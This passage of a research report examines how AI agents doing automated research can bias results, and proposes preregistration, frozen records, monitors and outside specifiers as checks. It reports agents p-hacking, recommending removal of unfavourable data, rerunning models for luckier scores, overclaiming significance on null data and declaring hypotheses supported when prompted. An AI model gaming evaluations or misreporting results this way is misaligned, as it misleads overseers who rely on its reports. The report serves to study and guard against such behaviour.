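The two agents' results are compatible, although their conclusions sound contradictory. Agent B's interval contains Agent A's estimate, so B's analysis was too imprecise to rule out the effect that A reported. The prompts also specified many of the analysis choices. Agent A had to use the survey's sampling weights and adjust for income, education, body mass index, smoking and other variables, while Agent B had to ignore the survey design and adjust for little besides age and sex. Each agent could try a second specification if the first didn't give the desired result, though it had to report both. The demonstration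 therefore shows that a user can steer an agent towards a preferred conclusion, but it is weak evidence of what agents do without steering.

Larger experiments left more of the choices to the agents. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) asked agents three questions, each with its own dataset: whether football referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players, whether AI assistance slows programmers down, and whether people who watch more television news hold policy views closer to their declared ideology. They fixed the quantity to estimate and left the rest of the analysis to the agent. They used four models and five versions of the prompt, which ranged from calling the hypothesis implausible to openly encouraging p-hacking (trying analyses until one gives a significant result).

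An AI auditor read the full transcripts of 4,946 runs and passed 3,303 of them. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed between the most sceptical prompt and the one that encouraged p-hacking by 34 percentage points on the television question and 66 on the programming question. The auditor rejected 57% of the runs with the p-hacking prompt and 21% of those with the sceptical one, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. Merely describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made a modest difference.

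In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026), by contrast, a stated belief was enough. The team gave each agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a short paragraph of opinion and told it to analyse the data rigorously. The four questions concerned immigration and support for the welfare state, coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body mass. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the hundred to report. The team ran 20 agents for each of two opposing beliefs on each question, which produced 160 reports.

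On the immigration question, the average estimates of the pro- and anti-immigration agents differed by 0.020. Among 42 human teams that had analysed the same survey, the difference was 0.028. When Miao and colleagues shuffled the data so that immigration had no relation to welfare attitudes, the agents still differed by 0.008 in the same direction.

An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of the 160 reports. People with doctoral-level statistical training then examined 40 of them, three people to each report, and 31 passed with a majority. The human reviewers often disagreed with one another, so a pass from them is not strong evidence that an analysis was sound. Even a perfect reviewer would have missed the main problem, because the reviewers saw only a summary of the reported analysis, as a journal's readers would, and not the 99 others that the agent had left out.

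Belief mattered much more in the study by Miao and colleagues than in the one by Bertran and colleagues, possibly because of the number of attempts. Miao and colleagues required every agent to fit a hundred models and look at the results after every ten. Agents with opposite beliefs produced nearly identical estimates in the first round, before they had seen any results. The gap widened over later rounds and again when the agents chose what to report. Similar gaps remained when the team fixed the quantity to estimate in advance, so a record that names only the outcome of interest would probably not have prevented them.

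That first round is encouraging for preregistration because it suggests that the agents' beliefs did little to bias their work until they had seen results. It does not test preregistration, though, since neither team compared agents that registered an analysis with agents that did not. The near-identical estimates are also averages over ten models, and an agent that had to register only one might still have picked the one it expected to favour its side.

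The same behaviour occurs in ordinary use. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that helps Meta's staff interpret product experiments. In some sessions, the agent recommended p-hacking, such as removing the readings from unfavourable days. Some users asked it whether any seven-day period showed a significant effect. Meta now audits finished sessions for such searches, and Daley and colleagues argue that teams should base launch decisions on the metrics, success criteria and duration they fixed before the experiment began.

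### What to record

Research on AI models involves more choices than survey analysis, because the experimenter also picks the models and writes the prompts. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) uses an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of estimates to move towards a number mentioned beforehand, to show how much these choices can matter. Combining nine models, three system prompts, three sizes of anchor, three ways of presenting it, five questions and two rules for outliers gives 2,430 versions of the experiment. On an index where people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6, the results ranged from below 0 to above 1. A researcher could have chosen three models from this set that all showed human-like anchoring and presented them as a robustness check.

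Vaccaro proposes a preregistration template for such experiments. Experimenters using it record the exact version of each model, its settings, its limits on time and text, and the full wording of every prompt, because small changes in wording can alter a model's behaviour. They also specify the main outcome, the statistical test, the rule for interpreting the result, and how they will handle refusals and malformed replies. If a model does the grading, they record its version and prompt too. Experimenters who plan to check the finding on other models or prompts must list them all beforehand and report them all afterwards.

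Vaccaro wrote the template for human experimenters. A laboratory that uses it for an automated researcher should also record the version of the researcher itself and add a probability to each prediction. Here is how the researcher in the honesty example might fill in the main entries:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Training on this dataset makes the model more honest under pressure. Probability: 75%. |
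| Prediction | The honesty score will rise by at least 10 points. Probability: 90% if the hypothesis is true, 10% if it is false, 70% overall. |
| Result that would count against it | A rise of less than 10 points, or a fall. |
| Analysis | The average score of the trained models minus the score of the untrained model, on all 100 prompts, with version 4 of the scoring program. A crashed reply counts as missing. |
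| Runs allowed | Three, with random seeds 1, 2 and 3. The report will include all three. |
| Stopping rule | Stop after the third run. Repeat a run only if it crashes before it produces a score. |
| Pilot runs | Eleven training methods, each tried on 40 other prompts. This one did best, with a gain of 18 points. |

The overall figure of 70% follows from the others: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. Asking for the two conditional probabilities as well forces the researcher to state how strong it thinks the test is. Here the strength is 0.9/0.1, or 9, and a reviewer who doubts that a false hypothesis would pass only 10% of the time can say so before the experiment runs.

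Readers can use the pilot entry to judge how much of the earlier gain to believe. A score of 60% on 40 prompts has a standard error of nearly 8 points. If eleven methods had no effect and their errors were independent, the best of them would still appear to gain about 12 points on average. The 18-point gain is therefore much weaker evidence than it would be if the researcher had tried only one method, and it is reasonable to register a lower prediction of 10 points.

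A plan can leave decisions for later if it includes the rule for making them. Vaccaro gives the example of a pilot that turns out too hard or too easy. The plan may be to lengthen the context if accuracy falls below 20% and switch to harder questions if it exceeds 90%. The experimenter may also explore freely if the report labels those findings as exploratory.

Vaccaro quotes Horton and colleagues, who wrote in 2023 that they could hardly see the benefit of preregistering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. She replies that the low cost makes it easy to search for a favourable version. A better argument for the sceptics is that a cheap experiment is also cheap to repeat on fresh prompts, and a lucky finding will usually disappear when repeated. But the repeat only tests the finding if the researcher keeps the analysis the same and reports the outcome either way, so it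 needs its own small preregistration.

### Freezing the record and logging pilot runs

The agent writes the record to a file, and a separate program computes its hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters even one character. The program stores the file, the hash and the time in a place where the agent has no permission to write. The record should also contain the hashes of the analysis code and of the list of prompts, so that the agent cannot change those unnoticed. The program that returns the scores should score only experiments that have a matching record.

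Human experimenters who use Vaccaro's template have to declare that they have not yet begun to collect data, and readers have no way to check. When the experimenter is an agent, a laboratory can check by having the program that launches the agent's jobs log every one. This log also records the pilot history, which is more reliable than relying on the agent's own count of the methods it tried. The pilots should use different prompts from the registered experiment, or the researcher will already know much of the answer.

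If several copies of a researcher share their results, the log has to cover every copy. In the Anthropic system of Chen and colleagues, an agent could truthfully say it had never run a method and still have seen another copy's score for nearly the same method on the shared leaderboard, in which case its prediction would deserve little credit.

Fifty copies of an automated researcher can also register fifty hypotheses, and the laboratory can then publish only the three that succeeded, each properly registered in advance. To prevent this, the laboratory needs to keep all registrations and their results in one list and report how many there were. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) recommends a central repository of this kind for all hypotheses that AI systems generate.

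A vague plan leaves the agent almost as free as no plan. Giving the plan to several fresh agents and comparing their results can show whether it is specific enough. Bertran and colleagues did something similar with the referee data, giving agents the analysis that one human team had documented and letting them depart from it where they thought best. The agents' estimates clustered around the human team's result, so the choices that the team had not written down had little effect on the estimate. If the estimates had scattered, the differences between the agents' analyses would have shown which choices the plan still needed to specify.

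### Scoring the predictions

Once the results are in, a program can grade the forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the prediction came true, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the prediction comes true and 0.49 if it fails, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

A single score is weak evidence of whether a researcher's confidence is justified, but an automated researcher can register dozens of predictions a week. Suppose it makes 20, each at 90%, and 12 come true. Its average score is (12 × 0.01 + 8 × 0.81)/20 = 0.33, worse than the 0.25 it would have received for saying 50% every time. The laboratory then knows to discount that researcher's confidence, at least on this kind of question.

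A researcher can also get a high score by predicting the obvious, such as that training will change the model's answers in some way. A reviewer should therefore consider both the average score and the strength of the tests, as shown by the registered conditional probabilities.

### What Anthropic's mini-papers register

In the study by Chen and colleagues, agents had to write a "mini-paper" about each method before training a model with it. The mini-paper contained an abstract, the motivation, related work, the training objective, the data, the settings and a declaration that the agent had used no forbidden data. The system froze the text under a permanent identifier and attached it to the result. One monitor checked the code against the rules. Another compared the code with the mini-paper and rejected the method if the two differed materially or if the mini-paper omitted something a reader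 would need to repeat the run. If the agent edited the code after approval, it had to get approval again.

This is a strict way of fixing a method, but the mini-papers do not register a prediction in the sense of the table above. The example Chen and colleagues publish is about sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with the user. The agent proposes training the model to stand by a correct answer when a user challenges it, and writes that it expects the effect to carry over to new questions. It does not say how much the scores should improve, how confident it is, or what result would refute its explanation.

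That omission matters little if the aim is only to find a method that works, because Chen and colleagues chose the benchmarks and the scoring formula themselves, so an agent could not redefine success after a poor result. It matters more if the laboratory wants to learn why a method works. If the sycophancy score rises by one point, the agent can say that its explanation was right and the effect small. If the score falls, it can blame the learning rate and submit a variation on the same idea. The study produced 1,601 methods, and if the agents had made a numerical forecast for each, readers could have calculated how often the agents understood what their own training would do.

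The published example also doesn't limit the number of runs. After the experiments, Chen and colleagues searched the agents' logs for cheating and confirmed it in 39 cases. In 26 of these, the agent had rerun the same model hoping for a luckier score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". One such rerun reached the top three on its leaderboard. If the mini-paper had stated the number of runs, the evaluator could have refused the extra ones automatically. A limit per method would not remove all luck, since the best of roughly 150 scored methods will tend to have an inflated score even if the agent ran each one only once, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

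### What preregistration achieved in human science

The evidence that preregistration changes results comes from studies of human researchers. It is strongest for Registered Reports, in which a journal reviews a study's plan and agrees to publish the study before the results exist. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports.

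Part of this difference may come from the choice of topic, since psychologists may prefer the format for hypotheses they doubt, and 41 of the 71 reports were replications of earlier work. But even among the other 30, only half found support. The format also both restricts the authors' freedom to adjust the analysis and makes the journal publish negative results that might otherwise have gone unpublished. A laboratory that logs every run of its automated researchers would already have a record of negative results without preregistration, so it should not expect registering predictions to produce the whole fall from 96% to 44%.

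*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large heart disease trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards, when investigators had to register that outcome in advance. Other things also changed over the same period, such as improvements in standard treatment, which left new treatments less room to do better. Still, 12 of the 25 later trials reported a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular outcome, and without registration, some of their investigators might have made that the main one.

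Registration can also achieve very little. In *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) collected 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in leading economics journals. The distribution of results did not differ meaningfully between registered and unregistered trials. Registered trials that also had a complete analysis plan showed significantly less p-hacking. Careful economists may be more likely to write such plans, so the plans may not explain the whole difference, but the comparison gives no reason to think that naming a hypothesis in a registry is enough.

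Researchers also depart from their plans without saying so. In *Comparing Dream to Reality* (2021), Claesen, Gomes and colleagues checked 27 studies that had earned a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science*. Two followed their plans exactly. One disclosed all its deviations, and nine disclosed none. A deviation may well improve a study, but readers can judge that only if it is disclosed.

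An advantage of automated research is that a monitor can compare the plan with the analysis line by line, which few reviewers have time to do. The monitor in Anthropic's system did this for every method. It was a copy of the same model as the researchers, Claude Opus 4.8, so it may miss whatever they miss. It should be more dependable at catching plain mismatches, such as a plan with 100 prompts and code that uses 90.

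The idea that registration would change AI researchers' results as much as it changed psychologists' results is an inference. An agent has no career to advance, but it may pick the more striking result if someone asks for a striking one. Researchers can measure how often agents do this, and one group has used that measurement to build an alternative to preregistration.

### Correcting for selection by replaying the agent

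In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for a compelling, defensible finding. If the agents had fixed their analyses in advance, about 5% of the reported results would have been significant by chance. The actual figures ranged from 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 98%, with GPT-6.1-Sol at 88%. Some agents adjusted their p-values for the number of analyses they had tried, but this did not solve the problem, because they had also chosen which analyses to count after seeing the data.

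A complete plan in the prompt would prevent this kind of selection, as Gunsilius and colleagues note, but it would also stop the agent from adapting its analysis to what it finds. Their method leaves the agent free and corrects the p-value afterwards. It relies on the fact that a laboratory can reset an agent and run it again without any memory of the first attempt, which nobody can do with a human researcher. The procedure is as follows:

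1. The agent analyses the full dataset and reports an analysis with a p-value, p.
2. A program applies the code for that analysis to many random subsamples of the data. It sorts them into those that give a p-value of p or lower and those that give a higher one.
3. A fresh copy of the agent, with the original prompt, analyses subsamples from both groups and chooses its own analysis each time.
4. The program counts how often the agent settles on the original analysis in each group. Call these proportions a₁ for the favourable subsamples and a₀ for the others.

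The corrected p-value is then

p × a₁ / (p × a₁ + (1 − p) × a₀)

Suppose the agent reports p = 0.03. On replay, it picks the same analysis in 30 of 40 favourable subsamples but only 10 of 40 unfavourable ones, so a₁ is 0.75 and a₀ is 0.25. The corrected value is 0.0225 / (0.0225 + 0.2425), or about 0.085, which is no longer significant at the usual 0.05 level. If the agent had picked the analysis equally often in both groups, the p-value would have stayed at 0.03. (The counts are invented.)

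In simulations, the correction brought the rate of false positives close to 5%. On data about the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 5.5 consistently chose the same specification. On real data about immigration and welfare, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search, yet it chose an analysis 2.42 times as often when its result was significant. An agent's own account of how it chose an analysis is therefore a poor substitute for measuring its choices.

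The method requires data made up of independent units, such as separate people, and an agent that behaves similarly on a subsample and on the full dataset. The agent must also describe its analysis accurately, because it judges whether a replay matches the original. The user must write the prompt without having seen the data, because the replays cannot reproduce a user's repeated requests for something better.

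Replays also take a long time. In some experiments, the agent took up to 157,000 times as long to choose an analysis as the computer took to run it. Replays could take even longer for an automated alignment researcher whose search includes training new models, because it would have to train them again in every replay. The method is better suited to the last stage of such a project, when the models' replies are already saved and the agent only has to decide how to analyse them.

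Miao and colleagues suggest a different use of repeated runs. They collect thousands of analyses that pass review and calculate an m-value, which measures how extreme the reported result is among them. For the immigration question, they gathered 4,392 analyses at a cost of about $100. Of the analyses the human teams had reported, 13.5% fell in the most extreme 5% of that collection, as did 40% of the statistically significant ones. The m-value helps a reviewer who has only the final report. But if the agents that produced the comparison analyses share the report's mistaken assumption, its result will look typical.

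### When a wrong theory predicts the right result

In the honesty example, the researcher can follow every step of this procedure and still reach a false conclusion. It registers a prediction that the average score will rise by at least 10 points, completes its three runs as planned, and finds that the score has risen from 60 to 85. By the researcher's own figures, the probability that the model has become more honest rises from 75% to 96%.

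But evasion predicts the same rise, so the test's true strength is only 1.125 and the probability should reach only 77%. Registration does not prevent this error, because the researcher had no need to alter its prediction to fit the result. Replaying the agent would not help either. If the researcher would have used the honesty score whatever the outcome, there is no selection to correct, and the p-value stays just as small.

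Scoring many such predictions might give a weak sign that the tests are too easy to pass. If false hypotheses pass 80% of the time, about 88% of the researcher's predictions will come true, although it forecast 70%. A laboratory that sees this pattern should check its tests, but it may instead conclude that the researcher is underconfident.

If the researcher had also registered a prediction that the number of honest answers would rise from 45 to at least 55, the result would have exposed the error, because the number stayed at 45. But a researcher that had not thought of evasion would have seen no reason to count honest answers separately from the score.

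## Having another model family or humans specify the experiment

The researcher in the honesty example registered its plan and followed it, but still went wrong because it had not thought of evasion. A person or a model from another family might have thought of it, so a laboratory can ask one of them to specify a separate test of the claim. This helps less if the outsider tends to overlook the same things as the researcher.

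### Keeping the researcher's assumptions out of the brief

The procedure is as follows:

1. Someone other than the researcher writes the claim in ordinary words. In the honesty example, it might read: "After training on this dataset, the model is more honest when a user presses it to say something false." The phrase "honesty score" does not appear.
2. The outside specifier receives the claim, access to the trained and untrained models, and a budget. It does not receive the researcher's reasoning, planned experiment, preferred measure or results.
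3. The specifier writes an experiment, the result it expects if the claim is true, and the result that would refute the claim. The laboratory freezes this document as it would a preregistration.
4. A person or a third model compares the two designs and lists every difference in what they measure and what they count as a refutation.
5. If a difference could change the conclusion, the laboratory runs both experiments.

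Suppose the outsider decides to count honest answers and writes that the claim fails unless the count rises. The count stays at 45 while the researcher's score goes up. Someone now has to read the replies to find out why the two tests disagree, and that reader will easily notice the evasions.

When specifiers conflict, a laboratory should investigate why rather than take a vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tests 15 models on multiple-choice questions. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. A vote can discard a correct answer that only one model gives, and it would also discard the possibility of evasion if only one specifier raised it.

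A model similar to the researcher should not decide which design is better, either. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) found that when nine language models marked other models' answers, all nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after adjusting for those models' accuracy.

Anything the outsider shares with the researcher can make the two designs less independent:

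| Shared context | Likely cost |
|---|---|
| Wording of the claim | The outsider needs a claim to test, but loaded wording brings the measure with it. "The honesty score rises" leaves nothing to test except the benchmark. |
| Researcher's reasoning | The outsider checks the steps it can see and is less likely to notice a missing one, such as the possibility of evasion. |
| Planned experiment | The job turns into a review. The outsider may improve the sample size and leave the basic idea alone. |
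| Preferred measure | In the honesty example, the measure is the error. |
| Results so far | A rise from 60 to 85 makes the claim look true, so a severe test seems less necessary. |
| Literature survey, code and datasets | Both designs may adopt the same standard benchmark and its scoring rule. |

These drawbacks are inferred from how conceptual errors arise rather than measured. Withholding context also has a drawback, because an outsider that knows too little may test a different claim or design an experiment the laboratory can't afford. A laboratory can reveal the context in stages by having the outsider commit to a design based on the claim alone, then read and criticise the researcher's plan.

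### Two checks that each miss a fifth of the errors

Suppose the researcher's experiment would miss 20% of conceptual errors, and so would the outsider's. If their misses are independent, 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of errors escape both experiments. But if the outsider has a 60% chance of missing an error that the researcher missed, 0.2 × 0.6, or 12%, escape both. That is three times as many, though still fewer than the 20% that would escape the researcher's experiment alone.

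More generally, if each misses a share m of the errors and the correlation between their misses is ρ, then

share that both miss = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

With m = 0.2, this gives:

| Correlation between misses | Outsider's chance of missing what the researcher missed | Errors both miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 20% | 4% |
| 0.07 | 26% | 5% |
| 0.38 | 50% | 10% |
| 0.50 | 60% | 12% |
| 0.56 | 65% | 13% |
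| 1 (identical) | 100% | 20% |

Software engineers once hoped to get something like the top row from multiversion programming, in which several teams separately write a program for the same job and the system takes a vote on the outputs. The method relies on the teams making mistakes independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). They had students at two universities write 27 programs from one specification, without working together, and ran every program on a million test cases. Most of the programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the cases, about ten times as many as independence would predict.

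Those programmers were different people who had not seen one another's work, yet their errors were not independent. They also shared a specification, so the experiment could not reveal mistakes in it. A laboratory has the same problem if it gives an outsider the researcher's plan and asks only for new code. The new code will expose some implementation errors, but it will not test the plan for conceptual ones.

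### How independent the model families are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On Helm, with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random choice would give 33%. On the HuggingFace leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the average was 42%, compared with 12.7% for random choice.

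Kim and colleagues' 60% is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, whereas the 60% in the example above is the chance that the outsider is wrong at all when the researcher is wrong.

They also found that sharing a developer raises models' agreement on errors less than high accuracy does. On Helm, two models from the same company agreed on their errors about 2 percentage points more often than two from different companies. Two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than two average ones. A different company name also doesn't guarantee a different model. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the team knew of no published connection between them.

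Goel and colleagues combined the frequency of shared errors and the choice of wrong answer in one measure, κp, also called CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement):

κp = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models pick the same option, averaged over the questions. It is calculated from the probabilities each model assigns to the options, or from only the chosen answers if the probabilities are unavailable. Chance agreement is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies as these two, if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. A κp of 0 means the models agree no more than chance, and 1 means they agree completely.

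Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. They are both right on 72% of the questions and both wrong on 12%. When both are wrong, they choose the same answer 60% of the time.

- observed agreement: 0.72 + 0.12 × 0.6 = 0.792
- chance agreement: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3 ≈ 0.653
- κp = (0.792 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) ≈ 0.40

Across the popular models they compared, Goel and colleagues found that κp rose with capability.

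Studies from 2026 find the same pattern in newer models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which reply was better in each of 400 pairs. The models were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. For n judges with error correlation ρ, Hossain and colleagues estimate the effective number of independent judges as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), which is about 1.4 for these three.

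Josef Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured 15 models from nine families. The error correlation averaged 0.53 within families and 0.46 between them on a mixture of benchmarks, and 0.40 and 0.38 on a harder benchmark. Using another family therefore helped only a little. Hossain and colleagues predicted in a preregistration that models from the same family would share more errors, but on one of their two datasets those models shared fewer.

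A larger panel of specifiers also can't catch errors that every model misses. Josef Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all of the models failed the same 17 (5.2%). He would have expected about 2% from the correlations between pairs of models.

A weaker model's errors may be more independent of the researcher's. When Hossain and colleagues paired a leading model with a small open-weight one (whose parameters anyone can download), the correlation between their errors was only 0.07. Suppose an outsider misses half of all errors, and its misses have a correlation of 0.07 with those of a researcher that misses 20%. Both would then miss about 11% of errors, slightly fewer than the 12% they would both miss if the outsider were a stronger model that missed 20% with a correlation of 0.5.

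That calculation probably overstates how useful the weak model would be for designing experiments. The small models chose the better of two replies 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A guess between two options is independent of anyone's errors and is right half the time, but a guessed experimental design will rarely expose evasion.

### From exam questions to experiments

These studies measure whether models get the same questions wrong. That is only a proxy for whether they would design experiments with the same flaw, and it could overstate or understate how often they would.

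The measured correlation could exaggerate how much models err together because some of the recorded errors may be mistakes in the answer key. Suppose two models are each right 96% of the time on two-option questions and err independently, but 4% of the official answers are wrong. Each model then appears to be wrong 7.7% of the time. Nearly all the errors they appear to share come from questions where the key is wrong and both models are right, which gives their errors an apparent correlation of 0.46. As models become more accurate, the key accounts for a larger share of their apparent errors, which could explain part of the finding that better models err together. Hossain and colleagues found that wrong labels made little difference to their results for weaker models, but those models make many more errors of their own.

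Models may also agree for reasons unrelated to knowledge. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for patterns in the errors of 24 models and found that the largest, apart from overall skill, was a preference for certain answer letters. The pattern, which came mostly from one very small model, followed the letter when he rotated the options. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) therefore compares agreement with what each model's own letter preferences would produce, rather than with a simple one-in-three baseline.

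The choice of baseline depends on the purpose. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares how often each pair of models gives the same wrong answer with how often other models' wrong answers to the same question coincide. This helps show whether two models are unusually similar. But if nearly all models choose the same attractive wrong answer, their agreement counts as normal under this baseline, even though a laboratory would want to know about such a widespread misconception. Models that failed the same question about Colombian law chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

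Multiple choice could also understate the problem, because it includes the right answer among the options. The researcher in the honesty example gets no list of options that includes "the model has become evasive". When Josef Chen gave his models graduate-level science questions without the options, every model failed on the same 12.7% of questions, a larger share than when they could choose from a list.

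Some evidence comes from tasks without fixed options. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and finds an average error correlation of 0.77, whereas human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. However, the human range comes from other research, and surprising events push everyone's errors in the same direction. If three forecasters each give a 30% chance of rain and it rains, they all make the same error, even if 30% was the best possible forecast.

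A laboratory can better estimate how often the other model family misses the same errors as the researcher's family by collecting past projects whose conceptual errors are now known and having both families design tests of the original claims. It then takes the errors that the researcher's family missed and calculates the share that the other family also missed. If the researcher's family misses 20% of the errors, the laboratory needs about 150 known errors to get 30 misses, and even then an estimated share of 60% has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way.

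### Claude Code and Codex on the immigration data

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, came closer to comparing research designs. They gave the coding agents Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.7) and Codex (running GPT-5.5) the question of whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, along with the survey data that 73 human teams had analysed. Each agent did the whole study 20 times without help or memory of earlier runs. The team compared the results with those of 20 human teams chosen at random:

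| | Human teams | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical models fitted | 342 | 1,058 | 359 |
| Number of immigrants and rate of arrival together in the main model | never | by default | only as a check |
| Used a multilevel model by country and year | 25% | 5% | 0% |
| Used only the original study's 13 countries | 25% | 50% | 30% |
| Estimates whose 95% interval included zero | 58.5% | 76.8% | 60.8% |
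| Concluded that immigration reduces support | 8 of 72 (all teams) | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

The agents differed on several basic choices. Claude Code put the number of immigrants and their rate of arrival into the same model to separate their effects, while Codex used separate models because the two are correlated. Codex used ordinary linear regression in 95% of its runs and never used logistic regression, while Claude Code used each in 70%. Even so, both agents' estimates averaged −0.008 standard deviations, and both usually concluded that the data did not support the hypothesis. This is fair evidence that the conclusion does not depend on the choices that varied.

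Other choices varied less. Alizadeh and colleagues recorded up to 174 decisions behind each statistical model and measured the overlap between two models as the number of decisions common to both divided by the number found in either. The median overlap was 0.55 between a Claude Code model and a Codex model, and about 0.45 both between two models built by humans and between two Claude Code models. By this measure, switching to Codex, another company's agent, gave no more variety than running Claude Code again.

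Both agents also differed from the human teams in the same direction on one outcome, a combined scale of support for social policy. The human teams built the scale from varied sets of survey questions, often guided by theory, while the agents tended to use a more uniform set. Nobody knows the true effect of immigration, so this difference doesn't show that the agents were wrong. But building a scale means deciding what counts as "support for social policy", the same kind of decision that went wrong in the honesty example. Here the second agent would have been little help in questioning the first agent's choice.

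The study also shows why the outsider should write down which result would refute the hypothesis. In another set of runs, the team told the agents to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code's estimates hardly changed, but it declared the hypothesis supported in 18 of 20 runs instead of 2, while Codex's count rose only from 3 to 5. Twelve of Claude Code's plans contained no rule for reaching a verdict, and it declared support in at least ten of those runs. Two designs can therefore measure the same thing and still lead to opposite conclusions if nobody has decided what would count against the hypothesis.

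### What people add

In the Anthropic study, Chen and colleagues tested whether agents do better when a person sets their starting direction. They collected 30 ideas for training methods from 28 researchers, who had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had each published on one of the problems in the study. They then started 30 runs from these ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups reached similar scores.

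More varied ideas did not help either. On jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into giving harmful answers), some teams of five agents received five different human ideas. They began with a wider range of methods than teams that shared one idea, but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods. The teams without any human idea finished highest, though their lead was within the margin of error.

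This is evidence that agents don't need human ideas to raise a score on a fixed set of benchmarks. It is only weak evidence about having humans specify experiments, because the researchers proposed methods rather than tests, and the study measured performance rather than errors caught. In the honesty example, a person who pointed out the evasion problem would have lowered the score. If the benchmark had given credit only for honest answers, the trained model would have scored 45 instead of 85.

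One pair of published proposals hints that people might add checks that an agent leaves out. The best human idea and the best agent method for reducing deception both train the model to stick to its own honest answers under pressure. The human proposal includes the check on hedging mentioned earlier, but the write-up of the agent's method does not. The agent may have had less reason to include one, since its standard briefing stated that hedging could not raise the score.

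Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, had human experts judge the research itself. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished machine learning papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 for model use. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' work and rejected both results, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

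The agents had done the engineering without help, and the main complaints were about concepts. In one study, on the personalities that language models adopt, the agent had picked traits by hand and used a measure that might be circular. In the other study, the agent had to detect when new data differ from what a model expects. It tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they did not work, and concluded that no such signal would, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

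An AI reviewer had already raised many of these points. The agents could consult a subagent that saw only the finished paper and a review form, so it shared little of their context. It objected to the hand-picked traits, asked how a fixed list of words could measure verbosity rather than topic, and pointed out that a seventh statistic might work even though six had failed. Kirgis and colleagues caution that this reviewer never accepted a draft, so it may reject everything. The reviewer also mixed the serious problems with many minor ones, while the human experts picked out the ones that mattered most.

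The two agents responded to the criticism mainly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and neither started again with a better experiment. A laboratory should therefore not let the researcher decide what to do with an outsider's design. If that design differs from the researcher's on something important, the laboratory must run the outsider's experiment.

When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the data-detection project with a second model family, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, that agent also ran experiments too small to support its conclusions. It improved in one respect on the Claude agent, which had mostly used artificial changes, by finding a dataset in which the change had occurred naturally. This was a single run, and the whole study covers only two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach to the question.

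Having people specify the experiments is expensive and slow. Chen and colleagues paid their researchers $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour. If a person needed four hours to design each test, covering all 1,601 of the study's methods would cost about $960,000 and take one full-time employee more than three years. A researcher could spend up to eight hours on an idea, and a team of agents working at the pace of the main runs would score about 25 methods in that time.

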